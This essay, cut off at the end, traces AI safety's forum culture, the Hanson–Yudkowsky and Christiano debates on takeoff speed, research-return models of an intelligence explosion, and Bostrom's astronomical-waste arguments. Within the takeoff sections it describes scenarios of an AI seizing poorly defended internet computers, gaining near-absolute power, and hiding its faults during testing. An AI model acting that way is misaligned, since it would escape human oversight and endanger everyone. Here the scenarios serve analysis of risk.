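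Hal Finney objected within the hour that almost nobody follows such rules, so anyone who did would keep giving offence and then waste time repairing it. Yudkowsky answered that the rules covered only what other people could say to him, and added the next day that they did not excuse spam or off-topic messages. Crocker was milder than the rules that bear his name. He wrote that he tried not to give offence, but that some people took offence at the plain content of an honest message. He agreed that politeness had evolved for good reasons, but said that pain had too, and that people could hope to transcend both.

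*Crocker's Rules*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, keeps nearly all of the 1999 version. People who declare the rules let others write to them purely to inform, and accept that it is their own fault if they are offended. SL4's statement of the rules had stressed that they were a discipline, not a licence to insult others. On LessWrong, at least one commenter still found that declaring them often came across as trolling, which is roughly the problem Finney had predicted.

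The name "Crocker's rules" links LessWrong's norms to the Extropians list. The rules are named after a member of that list, and a wiki for alignment researchers still explains them. This is much better evidence of where LessWrong's bluntness came from than the bluntness itself, since blunt talk is common among programmers.

### Probabilities and bets

The 90% and the 1% in the 1998 thread were bare judgements, with no data or calculation behind them. Putting them as numbers still had a use, because it let Bostrom see how confident Yudkowsky was and which step he doubted most. Over the next few years Yudkowsky became absorbed in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

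P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. Worley recalls getting some basic Bayesian reasoning so wrong in one exchange that Yudkowsky, in frustration, wrote a guide to Bayes' theorem.

The guide's main example is breast cancer screening. In it, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Among 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it will test positive. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, far lower than most people guess.

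LessWrong took from Yudkowsky the habit of applying Bayes' theorem to everything, including events that have never happened. Statisticians had used the theorem for generations, so AI safety could have picked up the theorem itself almost anywhere. Davis explained the habit to Metz using weather forecasts. If a forecaster says "70%" on ten occasions, the event should happen on about seven of them. Davis would use the same kind of number for an AI catastrophe. But a weather forecaster makes hundreds of forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, and nobody can build up a similar record on human extinction.

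Robin Hanson's "idea futures" were betting markets meant to make people lose money on inaccurate probability estimates. For example, traders might buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a claim turns out to be true. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, so anyone who is sure the true figure is 50% can expect to profit by buying. By December 1998 the proposal was familiar enough on the list for Bostrom to mention it without explanation, among the ways humanity might become better at deciding what to do next. *Extropians*, an index of the list's messages from around August 2000, includes a thread called "Vote on Values, Bet on Beliefs", which was Hanson's slogan for a government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies.

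The forecasting contests of the 2020s still score predictions, but often without trading. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study based on interviews with 15 people who build forecasting bots, describes a quarterly tournament in which the bots must answer questions without human help. Experts write the questions and specify in advance what will count as each outcome. The organisers then rank the builders by their bots' accuracy and divide $50,000 among them. Hanson is a plausible link between the list and this sort of contest, but psychologists and economists were also studying forecasts and prediction markets, so the list's influence is hard to measure.

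The community has not always decided whom to listen to by their record of predictions. In an October 2025 conversation that Davis published, Michael Vassar, a former head of the Singularity Institute, complained that Kurzweil's predictions had sounded ridiculous and come true, yet Yudkowsky had become the bigger name without a similar run of successes. Vassar's scoring is open to dispute. Bets also cannot settle the largest question, whether AI will cause human extinction, because nobody could collect on a correct prediction that it will.

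### Long posts and moderation

The early singularitarians published their longer work themselves. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered "a series of educated guesses" about life after the Singularity and drew on another of Yudkowsky's web documents, a 200-kilobyte design for an AI. Anyone could copy the essay if they kept it complete and marked any changes. Some debates were preserved in similar ways. A page at Hanson's university holds a selection of posts from the 1998 debate between Vinge and Finney and colleagues. MIRI later published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book made from their 2008 blog exchange.

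Posting to a mailing list or forum was quick, and it suited a subject that few journal editors wanted. Readers could raise good objections the day a post came out. But no editor had to find a critic who knew the field, and a weak post could become influential if the regulars liked it.

Volume was another problem for open forums. The index from 2000 lists 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day if they cover one month. Members wrote about gun laws, tofu and the Concorde crash. One complained about "gun issue trolling", and a notice asked members to read the updated rules. The singularitarians had responded by starting smaller, moderated lists.

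Yudkowsky turned this experience into a general rule in April 2009, two months after LessWrong opened. He wrote that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. A fool arrives, the regulars feel obliged to answer, the best of them leave for somewhere better, and the decline speeds up. He had been on Usenet, the discussion network that preceded the web, and had often run forums. He said he had seen communities of rationalists die because they trusted their moderators too little. He believed academics consider censorship a grave sin because fees and admissions already keep most people out of their discussions.

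Eliezer Yudkowsky urged LessWrong's readers to vote on comments. He expected some to hesitate to downvote a comment in case they merely disagreed with it, but he bet, without giving evidence, that nine times out of ten the comment really was bad. Voting spreads a moderator's work across many people, but if most voters share the same assumptions, they may vote down good objections to those assumptions along with the bad comments. The Alignment Forum limited membership to approved people, a barrier rather like the one he had described in academia.

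### The charge of insularity

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest outside study of these habits. It treats AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examines how members build and maintain that community through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

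They concluded that overlapping circles interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority) had merged into one community whose recruitment and research strengthen each other. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group on *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the forums' safety papers at night. Such people now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the community's ideas reach governments even when outsiders criticise them. Funding also helped, notably the grants that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund made in 2022 before his exchange collapsed.

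The study explains well how a reader of forum posts becomes a person with influence over AI. It does not show that AI safety is more closed than other fields, because it excludes neighbouring communities by design. Physicists and economists also recruit students, award prizes and cite their friends. When someone shared the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, the thread drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to read and could not find the main point, and the other comments were about who wrote it and how to format it. Nobody discussed whether the paper was right. Three comments are a tiny sample, but they don't support the claim that the community is open.

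Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk, by building their own intellectual ecosystem, got rid of academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Private vocabulary adds to the insularity, since outsiders have to learn what "foom" or "SL4" means before joining in. Writing for insiders is an old habit. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky regretted writing only for people who already knew the issues well enough to have taken a position.

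Defenders can reply that every specialty has its jargon, that the forums are free to read, that a reviewer's private report is no more open than a public comment thread, and that universities had largely ignored the subject when the forums took it up. These replies are fair for the 2000s but weaker now that universities employ people who could review the work. Some insiders agree with the critics. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, interviewees were asked about the community's big mistakes, and their answers included insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument.

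Much of the research has since moved to conferences and to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before or without peer review. Scholarly work also draws on the forum. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites a LessWrong guide to AI safety and its neighbours alongside journal articles. Machine learning researchers brought shared benchmarks, published code and formal review, but Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, thinks even those standards are too low for safety research. A benchmark score measures how well a system usually does, while a safety claim has to rule out rare disasters, possibly in a system that hides its faults during testing. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could apply.

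In a pilot study, Navaie scored ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, as the Extropians who asked for probabilities in place of certainty would have wanted. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie scored the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28%. The pilot also had no comparison group, so the rest of machine learning may do no better. But the ten papers dealt with mainstream topics such as training models on human feedback and testing them for dangerous behaviour. If the pilot is any guide, moving from forums to ordinary research papers has not been enough to get the claims checked.

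## Hard takeoff and the 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

The singularitarians expected a self-improving program to surpass humans almost at once, in a "hard takeoff" or "foom", an intelligence explosion lasting days to months. Good had not specified a pace, but Yudkowsky proposed one in a 1996 web essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. If AIs running on those computers took over the research, the first doubling would take them two years and the second only one, because they would then be thinking twice as fast. The next two would take six months and three months. The total would never exceed four years, however many doublings followed.

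The sum works only if every doubling takes the same amount of research. Much of the later debate about takeoff has been about whether it does.

By 2001 Yudkowsky treated a very fast takeoff as the normal case. Burden and colleagues quote his "default scenario" from the Singularity Institute's early years, in which the first self-modifying AI to surpass humans would at least potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world". He thought this followed directly from how fast such an AI could improve itself. He left open how much of that power a Friendly AI would choose to use. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" also dates from this period. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credit Yudkowsky's writings of 2001 and 2008 with popularising it, and think he may have coined it.

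### The two cases in 2008

Hanson opened the 2008 debate on Overcoming Bias by imagining a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of success.

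Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer behind the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

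Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the people who made them. A mouse makes an engineer a little more productive but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrites its own code improves its ability to make further improvements. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection of the posts, Yudkowsky calls this "recursivity" and uses it to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

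The rest of Yudkowsky's argument went roughly as follows. Evolution, which has no foresight, turned ape brains into human brains with fairly modest changes, and the resulting species went to the Moon. A small improvement in design can therefore produce a very large gain in ability. Humans then improved their knowledge and institutions but could not redesign their own brains, as an AI could. Once an AI's output feeds back into its own design, progress should either slow to a halt or accelerate rapidly. It would be steady only if diminishing returns were unusually well balanced against the gains from self-improvement.

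He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies away if each generation of neutrons is slightly smaller than the last, and grows if each is slightly larger. In Fermi's pile, the ratio reached about 1.0006, and output began doubling every two minutes. The physicists had stacked graphite and uranium for weeks with little visible result before the last small addition pushed the ratio above one. An AI project might likewise look unimpressive until shortly before it crossed a similar threshold. The AI could then take over poorly defended computers across the internet and hold them against later AIs.

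Hanson argued from economic history. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement had ever changed the world's growth rate much, and they produced humans, farming and industry. He roughly estimated that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to weeks or months.

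Hanson also expected fast change. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson said the gap between the best competitor and the rest widens when a few crucial design choices decide quality, or when past wins make the next one easier. It narrows when competitors depend on one another for supplies, share standards, or leak information that others can copy. The first form of life on Earth seems to have wiped out every rival, but farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers. Hanson attributed the smaller inequality mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the same in the next transition.

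Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, but he objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates the others. He argued that an AI could be more powerful than anyone else and still be Friendly if it valued the right things.

Neither case has an obvious flaw, and they are hard to compare. Hanson had data from only three transitions, none of which involved a mind that could edit itself. Yudkowsky had a mechanism but no measurement of how strong it was. Neither of them expected the kind of system that arrived, which used enormous amounts of hardware to learn from enormous amounts of human text. Hanson thought that emulations, detailed software copies of human brains, were a likely route, and he admired Cyc, a database of common sense that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights than on size.

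The book ends with Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which restates the dispute as a question about the returns on reinvested intelligence. Economists now describe it in a similar way.

### What hard takeoff implied for strategy

If the first self-improving AI gains nearly absolute power, the project that builds it decides the future for everyone. This premise made it reasonable for a tiny institute to plan to build a Friendly AI itself, since being first with the right design would matter more than being large. It also implied that every other AI project was dangerous, even if its staff meant well.

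A hard takeoff would leave room for only one attempt. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could recall or repair an AI that had already surpassed its makers, so the design had to be right before anyone switched it on. And if an AI could go from harmless to unstoppable in a week, researchers would get little practice from the systems of the preceding years and no clear warning. The sensible course was to work out the theory in advance. This is a large part of why the institute spent the 2000s on decision theory and the mathematics of goals and paid little attention to the machine learning of the time.

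Hanson, by contrast, wrote that anyone worried about a single dominant winner should favour whatever reduces the gap between competitors, including shared standards and leaks. To someone who believes in hard takeoff, this is close to the worst possible advice, because it would help careless projects catch up with the careful one.

### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, put the opposing view into a form that people could check. *Arguments about fast takeoff* (Christiano, 2018) defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He thought the real disagreement was about the period before very powerful AI, when he expected weaker systems to radically transform the world.

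Doubling in four years means average growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. World output now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than two decades to double. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than anything in modern economic history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, compares his definition with those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would count as moderate for Bostrom. "Continuous takeoff" is a better name for Christiano's view, since it doesn't specify how fast the change would be.

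His main reason was that a worse version of a technology usually comes first. He expected an AI that could raise annual growth to 50% to arrive years before one that could double the economy in a year. He answered the argument from ape brains by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so we can learn little from their lack of it. AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage and would probably notice one that was nearly within reach.

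Few periods in economic history fail the test. AI Impacts looked for periods in which output doubled without first doubling over an interval four times as long, and found them only in prehistory, such as between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. The output figures for those millennia are largely guesswork.

The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objected that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, because AI that starts as a tiny share of the economy might have no visible effect on output until it is about to become transformative. A reply, apparently by Christiano, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grew from almost nothing to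 100% of human output, so total output had already doubled.

That works for tripling but not for much faster growth. Suppose AI output rises smoothly, by tenfold a year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from an eighth of human output to ten eighths. Over the previous four years, the economy has grown by only about an eighth, plus whatever humans added, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test even though progress is smooth. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, with Anthropic an outlier. Revenue is only a rough proxy for output, but it puts the industry near the growth rate above which a smooth takeoff fails the test.

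### The 2021 exchanges

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of written conversations in late 2021, which MIRI published. Yudkowsky complained that the test misdescribed his view by making fast takeoff sound like an economy leaping from 3% growth to 3,000%. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so the 3,000% would never appear in the statistics. If he was right, nobody could use Christiano's test, which relies on output figures, to see the catastrophe coming.

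Others made the related point that slow takeoff, as Christiano defined it, depends on several conditions. Humanity has to survive long enough for output to double in a single year, and AI has to be useful enough to double the economy over four years without becoming superintelligent in the meantime. Someone who thinks superintelligence is only two or three years away should not expect a slow takeoff in this sense, because there isn't enough time for the four-year doubling.

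Christiano replied much as Hanson had. He argued that important technologies first arrive in poor versions, that investors put money into whatever seems to work, and that many well-funded groups are working on a technology by the time it is powerful enough to matter. One participant in the surrounding discussion recorded his estimate as 70% for a soft takeoff and 30% for a hard one.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because they expected similar things in the near future. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached it. This favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence. But the two companies announced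 their results within days of each other, which is closer to what Christiano and Hanson would have predicted about competition.

### Returns to research

The present form of the question drops the image of a program rewriting itself and asks about diminishing returns. Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of ability. Let R be all the research done so far, and suppose that

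A = R^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research quadruples software quality. If AI does all the research, the pace of research is proportional to A.

A doubles when cumulative research, R, grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The extra research needed is proportional to R, and research accumulates at a rate proportional to A, which is proportional to R^r. The doubling therefore takes time proportional to R^(1−r). R is 2^(1/r) times larger at the start of the next doubling, so each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the last.

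When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, they get longer, even though AI is doing all the work. The table starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months, the current pace of software progress that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
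|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | about 380 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 20 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3 years 9 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | about 20 months |

Yudkowsky's 1996 series has a ratio of 0.5. The formula approaches that value only as r grows without limit, so he in effect assumed no diminishing returns. But any r above 1 is enough for acceleration.

Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research by counting published papers and compared it with software progress in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, but one 90% interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research, because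 language models borrow ideas from other fields and company researchers publish little.

The second method used OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers, and it put r at about 0.96, this time just below the threshold of 1.

Computing power is the harder problem. AI researchers need it to run experiments, and more software does not create more chips. Ho and Whitfill guess from how companies divide their spending that experiments carry about two-thirds of the weight in research. If they are right, r shrinks to a third of its measured value and all their estimates fall below 1, so an explosion driven by software alone would not sustain itself.

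How far labour can substitute for computing power is therefore crucial, and the data don't settle it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and computing power are substitutes in one model, but in the other, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, each is of limited use without the other.

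Even a fairly strict limit on computing power can leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula in which the pace of research is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is computing power, L is labour, and the two have equal weight. A negative ρ means that a shortage of one input holds back the other. With ρ at −0.2 and unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and the pace rises by a factor of 2^5, or 32. So an infinite supply of brilliant AI researchers with today's chips would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold, which is enough to fit a year's progress at the current pace into under two weeks.

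Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) argues that some earlier estimates used figures for software progress that were too low, which made an intelligence explosion look less likely than it should have. But much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few inventions that help only at large scale, and a company short of chips could not easily repeat those gains.

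Physical limits would eventually stop the process in any case. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) assumes that software could improve by a factor of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ before reaching them, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback loop already sustains itself. In their model, it does when the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. They put the first at about 1, since research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. They put the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises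 research productivity by at least 15%.

They had almost no direct evidence for that middle number, so they estimated it from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The authors think the engineers overestimate their gains. On this evidence the loop is still too weak, though the authors believe it is getting stronger.

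They also describe how it could run briefly and then stop. If an algorithm already reaches half its theoretical maximum efficiency, AI can only double it. AI might also accelerate at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. That would be a hard takeoff inside the laboratory that barely affected the output figures used in Christiano's test.

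In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI does all the research. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a human researcher's daily work corresponds to about 500,000. That gives the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Frontier companies now employ thousands of people.

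They rely on Ho and Whitfill for the returns to research. Averaging the estimates for the three fields, they find that each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. The simple formula gives a ratio of 82% for the same r. Theirs is lower because their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of work. That assumption is generous because large teams duplicate effort, as the paper notes. Without it, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

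Their equation implies that after that point, if nothing intervened, all the remaining doublings, however many, would fit into about two more months. They warn that the model breaks down there, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. But it shows that continuous and hard takeoff can be two parts of the same curve.

The case for taking full automation seriously is stronger than it was a year ago. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of research and development AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They note that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, AI would be able to complete projects of several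 months by mid-2028. Many of these figures are Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about themselves, and lines of code are a weak measure of research. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

Forecasters were more cautious when the research organisation METR asked them in August 2025 whether growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median probability of 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If that is right, and world output doubles in a single year soon afterwards, there will have been no time for the earlier four-year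 doubling that Christiano's test requires.

### Dropped or restated?

Yudkowsky now relies less on speed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, still think that AI could improve itself very quickly, but the book's argument doesn't depend on it. Their central claim is that people can test their methods only before an AI is able to kill everyone, and that those methods must then work the first time once an AI is able to. This is the old "one attempt" argument, and it applies whether the transition takes a week or ten years. But a slow transition would give people more time to learn from weaker systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares also have to argue that the lessons would not carry over. Christiano and many machine learning researchers think that much of what they learn will carry over.

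Researchers more widely now describe hard takeoff as happening across a company's entire research operation rather than in a lone program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly says that recursive improvement can run through a mixture of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, without any one AI rewriting itself. Researchers also now predict a hard takeoff only if r stays above 1 and chips don't run short, and they usually expect it to take months or a few years rather than days.

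AI safety has mostly dropped the scenario of a small project overtaking the world from nowhere. So far, Hanson has been right that information leaks. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. But how much such a lead matters depends on the pace of progress. If progress ran ten times faster, four months would bring more progress than three years do at today's rate, and a company that was slightly ahead could gain the sort of advantage Yudkowsky had in mind.

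Part of this has a clear line of descent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's texts of 2001 and 2008, an article by Hanson from 2008 and Christiano's essay of 2018. Chan and colleagues cite Good and Turing for the idea, but not Yudkowsky, Hanson or Christiano. However, two of their co-authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had written Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which belongs to the same debate. Hinton posted on 3 October 2026 that the idea was old, but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, as Dong Jing (2026) reported for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

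## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and the size of the future at stake

Takeoff speed affects how people should prepare for superintelligence, but a donor also has to decide whether preparing is a better use of money than fighting malaria. The Singularity Institute was already making that kind of comparison in 2002, when it asked on its website, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It called the Singularity the most effective known way to turn a given sum into good for the greatest number of people. Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism* (2023), a working paper that treats the effective altruism movement as transhumanism in disguise, preserves the appeal.

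In another essay from 2002, the institute promised that smarter-than-human AI would directly solve problems such as cancer, AIDS, hunger and poverty. The reason to donate was to get the AI sooner, which would benefit people already alive. A claim like this needs some estimate of how much a small donation changes the outcome, but the passages Gleiberman quotes include none. *Singularity Summit 09* (2009), a blog post about that year's meeting, still recommended the essay from the suggested reading and quoted its guess that many supporters shared "a sense of being present at a critical moment in history".

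Bostrom's 2003 paper put numbers on the stakes and moved most of the beneficiaries into the far future.

### How Bostrom counted the lost lives

At the start of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) writes that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and that some of it is permanently lost every year. He then asks how many lives that energy could have supported.

Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so each computer could simulate 10²⁵ people at once, and computers across the supercluster could simulate 10³⁸. If each person lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom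 rounded up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom also gave a smaller estimate for readers who doubt that a person can exist in a computer. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, and the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second. Bostrom said the exact numbers didn't matter, only that they were huge.

Taken alone, this is an argument for hurrying. Bringing colonisation forward by one second would create more lives than any other charity could save. Most Extropians would have been content with that conclusion, and so would the singularitarians of 1999, who wanted the Singularity "as fast as possible".

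Bostrom also considered the possibility that humanity might never colonise space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions would probably delay colonisation by decades at most. Losing those decades matters very little compared with losing the whole future. He concluded that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

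The comparison is easy to reconstruct. Let p be the chance that humanity colonises space, T the number of years the colonised future would last, and v its value per year. The expected value is p × v × T. Now suppose that a delay of d years raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

(p + 0.01) × v × (T − d) = p × v × T

which gives d = 0.01T / (p + 0.01). If the future lasts a billion years and the chance of success is already 99%, d is ten million years. If the chance is 50%, d is nearly twenty million. A ten-year delay would pay for itself if it raised the chance of success by a millionth of a percentage point.

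The value per year, v, cancels out, so the choice between speed and safety depends on how long the future lasts and not on the 10²⁹ lives a second. That figure matters when someone compares existential risk with malaria or poverty.

In the 1998 thread with Yudkowsky, Bostrom was willing to postpone the Singularity by a year if that *greatly* improved everyone's chances. By 2003, he thought almost any improvement would justify a year's delay.

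Bostrom took much of his material from the transhumanists but drew a different conclusion. He cited Drexler on molecular machinery, Moravec and Kurzweil on the brain's processing power, and Vinge on the possibility of a singularity within our lifetimes. He thanked Hanson for comments. He also lamented the decay of "our great common endowment of negentropy". Negentropy means usable order, which is nearly the same as "extropy", but scientists used the word long before the Extropians existed, so the footnotes are better evidence of transhumanist influence than the vocabulary.

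### From cosmic endowment to longtermism

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called these resources humanity's "cosmic endowment", meaning all the matter and energy in space that a civilisation starting from Earth could one day use. He also gave a total instead of a rate of loss. Self-copying probes could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, depending on their speed. Pablo (2022), an editor of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reports that range from a later paper by Bostrom and two colleagues, along with totals of about 10³⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁸ digital ones.

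The smaller total assumes, as the book does, that one star in ten has a planet that could house a billion people for a billion years. At a century per life, each planet supports 10¹⁶ lives. The highest estimate of the number of stars gives 10¹⁹ such planets and so 10³⁵ lives. For the larger total, *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives an endowment of at least 10⁸⁵ computer operations. A brain running at 10¹⁷ operations a second needs somewhat less than 10²⁷ for a hundred-year life, so the endowment is enough for about 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom asked readers to picture the happiness of each life as one teardrop, with enough tears to fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

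The book ends by naming the reduction of existential risk as our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective".

Fundraisers were using the idea before the book appeared. The 2010 appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, asked donors to make a lasting impact on humanity's long-term future, whereas in 2002 the selling point had been cures for cancer and AIDS. The next summer's appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, said the institute planned a set of documents arguing that existential risk reduction was "optimal philanthropy". When Karnofsky criticised the institute, its director replied in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* with a passage in which Bostrom counts 10¹⁸ future lives on Earth alone. But a billion people for a billion years comes to 10¹⁸ *years* of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. This hundredfold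 error makes no difference to the argument, which is one reason critics distrust it.

The institute and the future effective altruists were by then reading each other's work. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reported that the charity evaluator's followers had asked several times about donating to the institute. Its writer was interested in the institute's community partly because so many members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible. Five years later, Bostrom spoke on "astronomical stakes" at the effective altruists' conference in San Francisco. EA Global's *Nick Bostrom* (2015) gives the topic as the opportunity cost of delayed technological development.

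Effective altruists later built the argument into longtermism. Its best-known number comes from a 2013 paper by Bostrom. Counting only the 10¹⁶ lives that Earth could support, he calculated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had cost fourteen cents per expected life saved.

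Bostrom coined the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delaying expansion into space, though he went on to argue that this loss was less important than the loss if humanity never expands, or expands badly. According to the forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the phrase in favour of longtermism usually mean the second kind of loss.

But the transhumanist ambition persisted. In a 2018 research update that Gleiberman quotes, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that never building human-level AI, and so never using the cosmic endowment, would be a tragedy on the same astronomical scale as AI wiping us out. People can want to prevent extinction for the sake of those now alive without believing this.

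### The premises

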